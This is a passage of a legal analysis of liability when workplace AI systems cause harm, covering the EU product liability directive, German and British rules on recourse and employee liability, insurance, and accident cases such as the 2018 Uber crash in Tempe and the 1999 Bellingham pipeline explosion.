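Under the 1985 rules, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates keeps control of the product. If the camera works well in January but starts failing to detect people after an update in February, the maker is liable for the February version.

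A maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update. Suppose the gas AI's provider learns in August that the model underestimates demand in a frost, but delays the correction until spring. The German government points out in the notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the directive does not itself oblige makers to supply updates. But the provider still has to compensate people if the lack of an update leaves the product unsafe.

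Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it is not a defence that the model learned the behaviour by itself.

Providers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence will rarely help the maker of a camera that misses crouching workers, because the maker could have found the defect by testing the camera with people crouching. The defence is more plausible for a failure that appears only in a rare combination of conditions, though a court may ask why the provider sold a system whose failures nobody could predict. Countries can exclude the defence under certain conditions. Finland's draft does so,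 while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it, according to Freeman and colleagues.

An employer that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent can legally become its manufacturer. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases or changes the nature of an existing one. Connecting the advisory gas AI to the governors probably meets both conditions. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could also be a substantial modification.

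An employer that substantially modifies an AI system and uses it only in its own network is probably liable, because the directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. The directive's wording makes this slightly uncertain. Liability also requires the company to make the modified product available or put it into service, and "putting into service" applies only to products not previously on the market. The employer can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part it did not change. The first provider remains liable for defects that existed before the modification.

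A claim expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. Substantially modifying the product restarts the period.

### Getting the evidence

The worker has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard when the provider holds the training data, test results and software versions, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

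A court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence if the worker has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. The recitals also allow courts to order the provider to compile new documents from existing data, such as a table of every test in which the camera missed someone.

Courts must also presume certain facts, although the provider can rebut each presumption:

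- The product is defective if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- A defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- Either or both of these points hold if the worker faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

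The last rule could matter most for AI. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a gap in the training data caused the camera to miss the worker. Many national courts normally require proof much closer to certainty, but under the directive a likely explanation can be enough. The worker doesn't have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, which may make the presumption easier to use there, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

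The presumption about safety requirements links liability to the AI Act. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that sells a high-risk system without a working override will probably face a presumption of defect. The recitals mention products that lack logging functions required by law, so if the machinery rules due by August 2028 require the camera in Case A to keep a log, a missing log could help the worker's claim.

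Germany has gone further on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman, its Act lets courts order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. A worker suing the camera maker could therefore ask for the employer's near-miss log. The employer may have grounds to refuse, because German law lets witnesses withhold answers that would directly cause them financial loss. If it refuses, the court does not presume that the camera was defective.

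*Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about disclosure of evidence at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026. Germany's chamber of industry and commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, while the federation of consumer organisations wanted claimants to get evidence before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany could extend disclosure to third parties. The directive's recitals suggest that it can, since they list third-party disclosure among the matters the directive leaves unregulated.

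### Can the provider blame the overseer?

An overseer's mistake usually does not reduce the provider's liability, unless the overseer is also the victim. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the provider's liability if a defect also caused the damage. But if the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it altogether.

If the camera in Case A is defective and the driver could have stopped in time but was looking at a phone, the provider still owes the pedestrian full compensation, because the driver is a third party to the pedestrian's claim. If the person hit is a worker who saw the truck coming and ignored a red light, the court can reduce the claim. Similarly, an overseer injured by the robot arm they oversee may receive less if they ignored an alarm.

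Employers make most of the decisions a provider might complain about, such as those on staffing, training and whether to install updates. For the injured worker, these decisions are also acts of a third party. The German notes give failure to install safety updates as an example of the injured person's fault, but a warehouse worker has no control over the truck's software.

The provider has a better chance if it denies that there was a defect. It might argue that it designed the gas AI to work with an attentive operator, and that the combination was safe. The recitals make this difficult, because foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machinery user's loss of concentration. Research on automation bias could therefore become evidence against providers, for example when a safety case ignores the very predictable problem that one operator will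 not stay alert all winter.

The provider could also argue that the overseer's conduct was the only cause of the harm. If the gas AI set a safe pressure and the operator changed it to a dangerous one for no reason, no defect caused the harm. But if the operator changed it because the screen showed a wrong reading, the display may be defective.

### Dividing a loss of €1 million

Whoever pays the worker may be able to recover some or all of the cost from others. Manufacturers liable for the same damage can claim against one another, but the directive leaves a manufacturer's claims against an employer to national law. The table uses an example in which the worker's loss is €1 million and the provider is 60% responsible and the employer 40%.

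| National rule | Provider pays | Provider recovers | Provider's final cost | Who bears the remaining €400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recourse against the employer | €1 million | €400,000 | €600,000 | The employer |
| Employer immune, provider liable in full | €1 million | Nothing | €1 million | The provider |
| Employer immune, provider's liability cut to its share | €600,000 | Nothing | €600,000 | The accident insurer and the worker |

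British law is close to the first row, because a provider can generally claim a contribution from a negligent employer. Many American states follow the second row, and others compromise between the two. Illinois, for example, lets the manufacturer recover from the employer up to the amount the employer owes in workers' compensation.

The second rule is harshest on providers that are least to blame. A provider that was only 10% responsible would still pay the full €1 million, compared with €100,000 under either of the other rules. The rule also weakens the employer's reason to oversee the AI properly, because the provider pays for the employer's mistakes.

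### Germany's rule and the directive

Germany follows the third row. In a 2014 ruling reproduced by Omnilex (2014), the Federal Court of Justice held that if one of two responsible parties is immune under accident insurance law, the victim's claim against the other can be limited to what that party would finally have borne if the immunity had not prevented recourse.

Suppose the €1 million consists of €800,000 for treatment and lost earnings, which the accident insurer covers, and €200,000 for pain and suffering. If the court cuts both parts by 40%, the provider pays the insurer €480,000 and the worker €120,000. The insurer bears the remaining €320,000 itself, and the worker loses €80,000. The insurer could try to recover the €320,000 from the employer, but only if the employer was at least grossly negligent.

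This rule's compatibility with the directive is doubtful. Article 13 forbids reducing the provider's liability because of a third party's act, and Article 15 forbids national law from limiting that liability towards the injured person. Member States may not offer less protection than the directive unless it expressly allows them to. On a plain reading, the worker should get the full €200,000.

The best argument for the German rule is that Article 13 applies "without prejudice to national law concerning rights of contribution or recourse". German courts derive the limit from those rights, since it is meant to spare the provider a cost it could otherwise have passed on. The 1985 directive had a similar provision, and the German rule has existed alongside it for decades. The recitals also place social security schemes outside the directive, although this protects the insurance benefits more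 clearly than it protects a cut in the provider's liability.

The objection to the rule seems stronger, because recourse concerns how the responsible parties divide the cost afterwards, while the German rule reduces what the victim receives. Germany's new Act doesn't resolve the question. It repeats that a third party's act does not reduce liability to the victim. The government's notes on this provision add that it does not govern recourse between the responsible parties, but they do not mention employer immunity. The Bundestag changed only the disclosure provision, so this part of the bill became law as drafted.

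The European Court of Justice may have to decide whether the German rule stands. If it rejects the rule, the provider would owe the full €1 million, and Germany would have to decide whether to let the provider recover some of that from the employer. Until the court rules, injured workers and accident insurers have good reason to claim the full amount.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can't take away the injured person's rights under the directive, but it can change who finally pays. The most direct way is an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other party. If the employer in the second row had promised to cover 40% of such claims, the provider's final cost would fall from €1 million to €600,000. In many American states, a clearly written indemnity is enforceable even where the employer is immune from ordinary recourse.

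An employer would be wise to limit any indemnity to losses it caused by ignoring the instructions. A promise to cover all losses "arising from inadequate supervision" is much riskier, because almost any AI accident looks like inadequate supervision in hindsight.

Contracts also determine who bears the employer's own losses. Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the gas AI costs €50,000 a year and ruins a compressor worth €800,000, such a cap would leave the gas company with €750,000 of the loss. German courts often strike down caps in standard terms, particularly for gross negligence, so the company should check which country's law governs the contract.

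The directive can protect small software companies from having to reimburse a manufacturer for compensation. If a truck maker integrates a start-up's vision software and agrees to waive recourse, it cannot recover the compensation from the start-up. The injured worker can still sue the start-up directly. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their bills. The German government considers it unnecessary because companies can already waive recourse by contract.

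Matheson advises makers of medical products to settle who may change each piece of software that affects safety, who monitors how well it works, and who orders a fix. The same points would be worth settling in a contract for the gas AI. The contract should also give both sides access to the logs after an accident, since neither can show its share of responsibility without them.

An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay, so insurance matters too. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' and professional liability.

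An exclusion for generative AI probably would not apply to a camera that classifies what it sees, but it probably would apply to an agent built on a large language model. A company that replaced the first with the second could lose cover without noticing. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) advises insurance brokers to check existing business policies for gaps under the new product liability Act. An AI exclusion in a private policy would not affect a German worker's statutory benefits, but it could leave a small provider unable to pay the statutory insurer's claim.

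### American workers' suits against makers

In July 2015, a robot at a car parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, entered the section where Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, was working and crushed her head. Her death led to the best-known recent American suit over a robot accident. According to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*, the safety regulator found that the plant had not used lockout, the procedure that cuts off a machine's power during maintenance, and fined the employer $7,000.

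Holbrook's husband sued five companies connected with the robots but not the employer, which Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* describes as a non-party. A judge dismissed one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines was involved. The parts maker Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the employer, left the case in 2021 because state law barred the negligence claims, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Prodomax, which built the assembly lines, settled midway through the trial, so the case set no precedent on how to divide responsibility between an integrator and an employer that skipped lockout. Bloomberg Law's *Man Whose Wife Was Killed by Factory Robot Settles Mid Trial* reports that the terms are confidential.

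After a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant, a jury awarded his family $10 million in 1983. A company that services a machine can also be liable. Chatha's *$10.3M Verdict in CT Workplace Injury Lawsuit* describes a Connecticut case in which the operator of a cardboard-cutting machine won damages from a firm that had assessed and serviced it.

None of these cases depended on a learned model. In the one closest to Case A, a jury found in 2026 that a Daimler truck was not defective for lacking a driver-assistance system that could detect pedestrians, according to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended Daimler. The jury assigned 85% of the fault for a pedestrian's death to the driver and the driver's employer, 15% to the victim, and none to Daimler. The victim was not a worker suing over a workplace accident, so employer immunity did not prevent the jury from putting most of the cost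 on the employer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. According to Covington & Burling, it would have let courts presume causation in some circumstances and harmonised the rules for disclosing evidence about high-risk AI.

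Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules in October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

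Neither side's argument quite fits the withdrawn proposal. The charger comparison describes strict liability, which the Product Liability Directive already imposes on makers of AI, but the proposal would still have required victims to prove fault. In her reply, Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

The withdrawal matters most to people with claims against deployers, or with losses that product liability does not cover. A customer who fell ill because the gas company left one operator to watch too many districts would have found it easier to prove causation. So might a forklift driver who lost pay because of a faulty rating. Van Sparrentak also wanted liability for harm during the development and testing of AI. The new directive largely excludes such harm, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into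 service.

A more ambitious option is to make deployers strictly liable too. The European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI in 2020, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Victims would not have to find out what went wrong inside an opaque system, and companies would have a reason to prevent every accident they could at reasonable cost. A gas company could no longer defend itself by showing training certificates for an overseer who had no realistic chance of intervening.

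Strict liability also has drawbacks. Providers will pass their expenses on to customers, and some may stop selling useful products. The Daimler verdict illustrates the problem, because a maker that installs an imperfect pedestrian detection system risks paying damages when it fails to detect someone, but may owe nothing if it installs no system. The EU directive could also encourage makers to leave detection out, since it does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. Regulators can counter this by requiring detection systems on new trucks.

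The case for making providers strictly liable for physical injuries is strong, because they know most about the system and can correct it for every customer at once. The case for making employers strictly liable too is weaker where accident insurance already pays their workers without proof of fault. It is stronger for injuries to the employer's customers and neighbours, who have no such insurance and no say in how the employer oversees its AI.

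## Can the individual overseer be held liable?

Yes, an overseer can be held liable, though the AI Act does not fine overseers for their mistakes and employment law can limit how much they have to pay. After an accident, an overseer may face a damages claim from the victim, a claim from the employer for its own losses, dismissal, or criminal prosecution. Employers and insurers often end up paying the damages, but the overseer personally bears any dismissal or conviction.

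### The overseer's own duties

The operator in Case B uses the gas AI under the company's authority, so the company is the deployer and owes the duties in Article 26 of the AI Act. The Act's fines apply to "operators", which in the Act means providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, not control-room operators. However, *Recital 13* also counts individuals as deployers, so a self-employed engineer who brings a high-risk AI tool to a customer's boiler could be both deployer and overseer.

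An employee's duties come from the employment contract and workplace safety law. If the gas company's procedure requires a check before every frost, an operator who skips it breaches the contract but not the AI Act.

Under Article 13 of the 1989 European Union directive on workplace safety, workers must, as far as possible, take care of their own safety and that of other people their work affects. They must use machinery correctly and immediately report any situation they reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger. But they owe this care "in accordance with" their training and the employer's instructions. A forklift driver whose only instruction was to rely on the camera has hardly breached Article 13 by relying on it.

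The directive sets no penalty for careless workers, so the consequences depend on national law. In Britain, an employee who fails to take reasonable care for others at work commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

### Claims by the victim

In Britain and Germany, a person who carelessly injures somebody at work can be personally liable, even if the employer is liable too. Victims usually prefer to sue the employer because it has more money and insurance.

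In Germany, employer immunity extends to fellow employees, so the injured colleague in Case A can't sue the driver. The insurer can still seek recourse against the driver for gross negligence, but it may waive some or all of its claim in view of the driver's finances.

The gas operator has less protection because customers are outsiders. A customer who fell ill in an unheated flat could sue a careless operator for the full loss. German law then lets the operator require the employer to cover the share it would bear under the rules described below, but this right is worth little if the employer is insolvent.

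### Claims by the employer

German labour courts limit what employees owe their employers for mistakes at work. Since 1994 the limits have applied to all work done for the business, not just dangerous tasks. The examples below show how a court might classify the gas operator's conduct.

| Degree of fault | Example in Case B | What the operator owes the company |
|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Selects the neighbouring district by mistake during a burst of alarms | Nothing |
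| Ordinary negligence | Acknowledges a low-pressure alarm and forgets to return to it | A share, which depends on factors such as pay, the danger of the task and whether the company could have insured the loss |
| Gross negligence | Mutes the alarm to watch a film | Normally the whole loss, but a court can reduce it if it is far out of proportion to pay |
| Intent | Cuts the pressure in order to cause damage | The whole loss |

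In 2010 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a cleaner at a medical practice who tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner and pressed the button that shut down its magnet. The damage exceeded €30,000. The cleaner had been grossly negligent but had to pay only €3,840, a year's wages from the job.

The employer must prove the employee's fault and can't use the employment contract to make the liability rules harsher, so a clause making the overseer "fully liable for undetected AI errors" would be invalid. The reasons for limiting employee liability apply well to AI oversight, because the employer chooses the system, organises the shifts and can insure against losses.

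British law is much harsher in principle. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same employer. The employer's insurer compensated the father and then sued the driver in the employer's name. The House of Lords allowed it to recover the full amount, although the driver had only been careless. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The agreement isn't law, and it covers only injuries to fellow employees, so it would not help an operator who ruined a compressor.

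### Dismissal

These limits on damages do not protect the overseer's job. A German employer must normally give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct, but can dismiss at once if the misconduct is serious enough. A British tribunal asks whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses. Neither country requires the employer to show that anyone was hurt. Rules against reprisals, where they exist, mainly help an overseer who stopped a machine, not one who failed to stop it.

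### Criminal prosecution

The labour courts' limits don't apply in criminal cases. In Germany, ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction if it injures or kills somebody. Only individuals can commit crimes there, while companies pay regulatory fines, so a prosecutor seeking a conviction has to charge a person. That person may be the manager who approved the rota rather than the operator. English law requires gross negligence to convict an individual of manslaughter, and has a separate offence of corporate manslaughter.

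### Elish's argument

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame for accidents and so protecting the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary published by EPIC, an ethnography organisation, this happens "at the expense of the nearest human operator" and may be accidental or intentional. Memex, the blog of the Observer columnist John Naughton, links the idea to the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, and to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

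According to the argument, the operator had little control over the failure but still took most of the blame, and evidence can test both claims.

### The Tempe crash

There is no well-known conviction of a factory or control-room overseer over the failure of a learned AI system, so the usual example is the Tempe road accident. That case involved a learned system, a person whose job was to watch it, a death and a full public investigation. It differs from industrial cases partly because Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television, while company rules usually govern a gas operator's phone use.

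According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist at different times. Each time the classification changed, the car stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never predicted that path correctly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected that a collision was imminent but suppressed braking for a second, partly so that the driver could take over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

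The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish assumes.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber knew before Herzberg died that drivers were breaking its phone rule. From April 2017 to February 2018, it identified 18 who had done so, dismissed nine and retrained the other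 nine.

Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to a neighbouring county's attorney. In a short letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but accepted a guilty plea to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years' supervised probation and required Vasquez to compensate victims for their economic losses.

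Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Elish's second claim therefore fits the criminal outcome, since only the driver was convicted, but not the civil settlement or the NTSB's findings.

### The Bellingham pipeline

A closer comparison with Case B is a pipeline accident in Bellingham, Washington, on 10 June 1999, which involved an ordinary control system without AI. About 237,000 gallons (900,000 litres) of petrol escaped into a creek and caught fire, and two boys and a young man died.

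According to the NTSB report, the pressure rose as usual when the controller switched the flow to another terminal. The controller tried to start another pump, which was the normal response, but the control system did not carry out the command, probably because a colleague had been adding database records to the live system. The controller telephoned an electrician to shut down a different pump by hand. A valve then closed, and the pressure burst a pipe that excavators had damaged in 1994.

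About 45 minutes later, the controller restarted the pipeline with a supervisor's approval, which sent more petrol into the creek. The same valve had closed 41 times in about six months without a rupture. The company had not finished the screens for the new terminal, so the controller had no ready display of the pressure trend that would have revealed the leak.

In a summary, the NTSB (2002) blames the excavation damage and several failures by the pipeline company, including its work on the live control system. The summary does not list the controller's actions among the probable causes.

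Prosecutors nevertheless charged the controller, along with two companies, a manager and the control-room supervisor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Pipeline Companies and Three Employees Enter Pleas in Criminal Case* (2002) reports that the manager and supervisor pleaded guilty to a felony concerning staff training, which carried up to five years in prison. The controller faced a misdemeanour charge of negligently causing the spill, which carried up to one year. The companies agreed to pay $36 million in fines and civil penalties. A court sentenced all three employees in June 2003, according to the EPA's *Two Companies; Three Former Employees Sentenced in Fatal Washington State Gasoline Pipeline* (2003).

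The boys' parents received a $75 million settlement. McClary's *On this day* reports that they had sued the three employees as well as the companies, and that the companies paid. The Seattle Times' *Families settle for $75 million in Bellingham pipeline explosion* (2002) lists only companies as defendants.

Elish's first claim fits the rupture well, because the controller tried to respond and the system did not carry out the commands. It fits the restart less well, because restarting was a decision, though the controller made it with poor information and a supervisor's approval. Her second claim fits badly, because the managers faced heavier charges than the controller and the companies paid large sums. Prosecuting the operator does not necessarily shield everyone else from liability.

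### The case for personal responsibility

An overseer who could never face consequences for carelessness would have one less reason to be careful. A company can provide good screens and enough staff, but it still depends on the overseer to stay attentive.

Some overseers are reckless. In February 2016, a rail signaller at Bad Aibling in Germany was playing a phone game on duty. The signaller overrode the automatic signals that kept trains apart on a single track, and two trains collided, killing 12 people. A court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide. The signaller was not a scapegoat for the technology, because the automatic protection had not failed.

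The threat of punishment works best on choices, such as whether to play a game or start a television programme. It does much less to stop attention from fading during a quiet shift, because nobody decides to let that happen. Some Uber drivers used their phones even though they knew they could lose their jobs for it, which suggests that even choices are hard to deter if the company rarely checks.

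Prosecution can also make accidents harder to learn from. The Bellingham controller and supervisor declined to speak to the NTSB because of the criminal investigation, so the investigators never found out whether the controller had looked at any pressure trends before restarting the line. Another pipeline company would want to know that. This is a good reason to reserve prosecution for reckless conduct and to handle honest mistakes through retraining.

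### When blame is fair

Blaming an overseer is fair only if they had:

- **Time:** a competent person could have noticed the fault, understood it and acted before the harm.
- **Information:** the screen, the alarms or their own senses gave them a usable sign that something was wrong.
- **Training:** they had learned what that sign meant and what to do about it.
- **Power:** the controls worked, and they could use them without permission or fear of punishment.

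These conditions are close to those that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. Courts consider similar facts when deciding whether somebody was negligent, but the conditions are not a legal test. An overseer can meet all four without having done anything wrong, because even a competent person sometimes misjudges a situation. To be negligent, the overseer must also have taken less care than a competent colleague would have taken in the same position.

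Vasquez met all four conditions, with a few seconds to spare, so some blame was fair. The Bellingham controller lacked the power to prevent the rupture and may have lacked the information to avoid the restart.

In Case B, homes lose gas 20 minutes after the AI's mistake, and the operator needs about 17 minutes to respond. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

| What happened | Missing condition | Is it fair to blame the operator? |
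|---|---|---|
| Two other alarms came first, so the response took 21 minutes | Time | No, unless the gas alarm was clearly the most urgent |
| A pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading | Information | No |
| Nobody had explained that the AI underestimates demand in a frost, and the operator trusted its forecast | Training | Mostly not |
| The operator needed a manager's approval to switch off the AI, and the manager didn't answer | Power | No |
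| The operator took a real alarm for a sensor fault and checked the sensor first | None | Only if a competent colleague would have raised the pressure first |
| The operator muted the alarm to watch a film | None | Yes |

The operator who watched the film could face all four consequences. In Germany, muting the alarm would probably be gross negligence. If the company lost €100,000 and the operator earned €4,000 a month, a court that followed the MRI case might limit the company's claim to about a year's pay, or €48,000. If a customer became seriously ill, prosecutors could also consider charging the operator with negligent bodily harm. They should still ask why one person could silence a safety alarm without anyone else noticing.

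An overseer who lacks one of the four conditions should report it in writing before an accident. Article 13 requires workers to report any shortcoming they notice in safety arrangements, for example that three districts are too many for one operator. If the company changes nothing, the report is good evidence that it knew about the problem.
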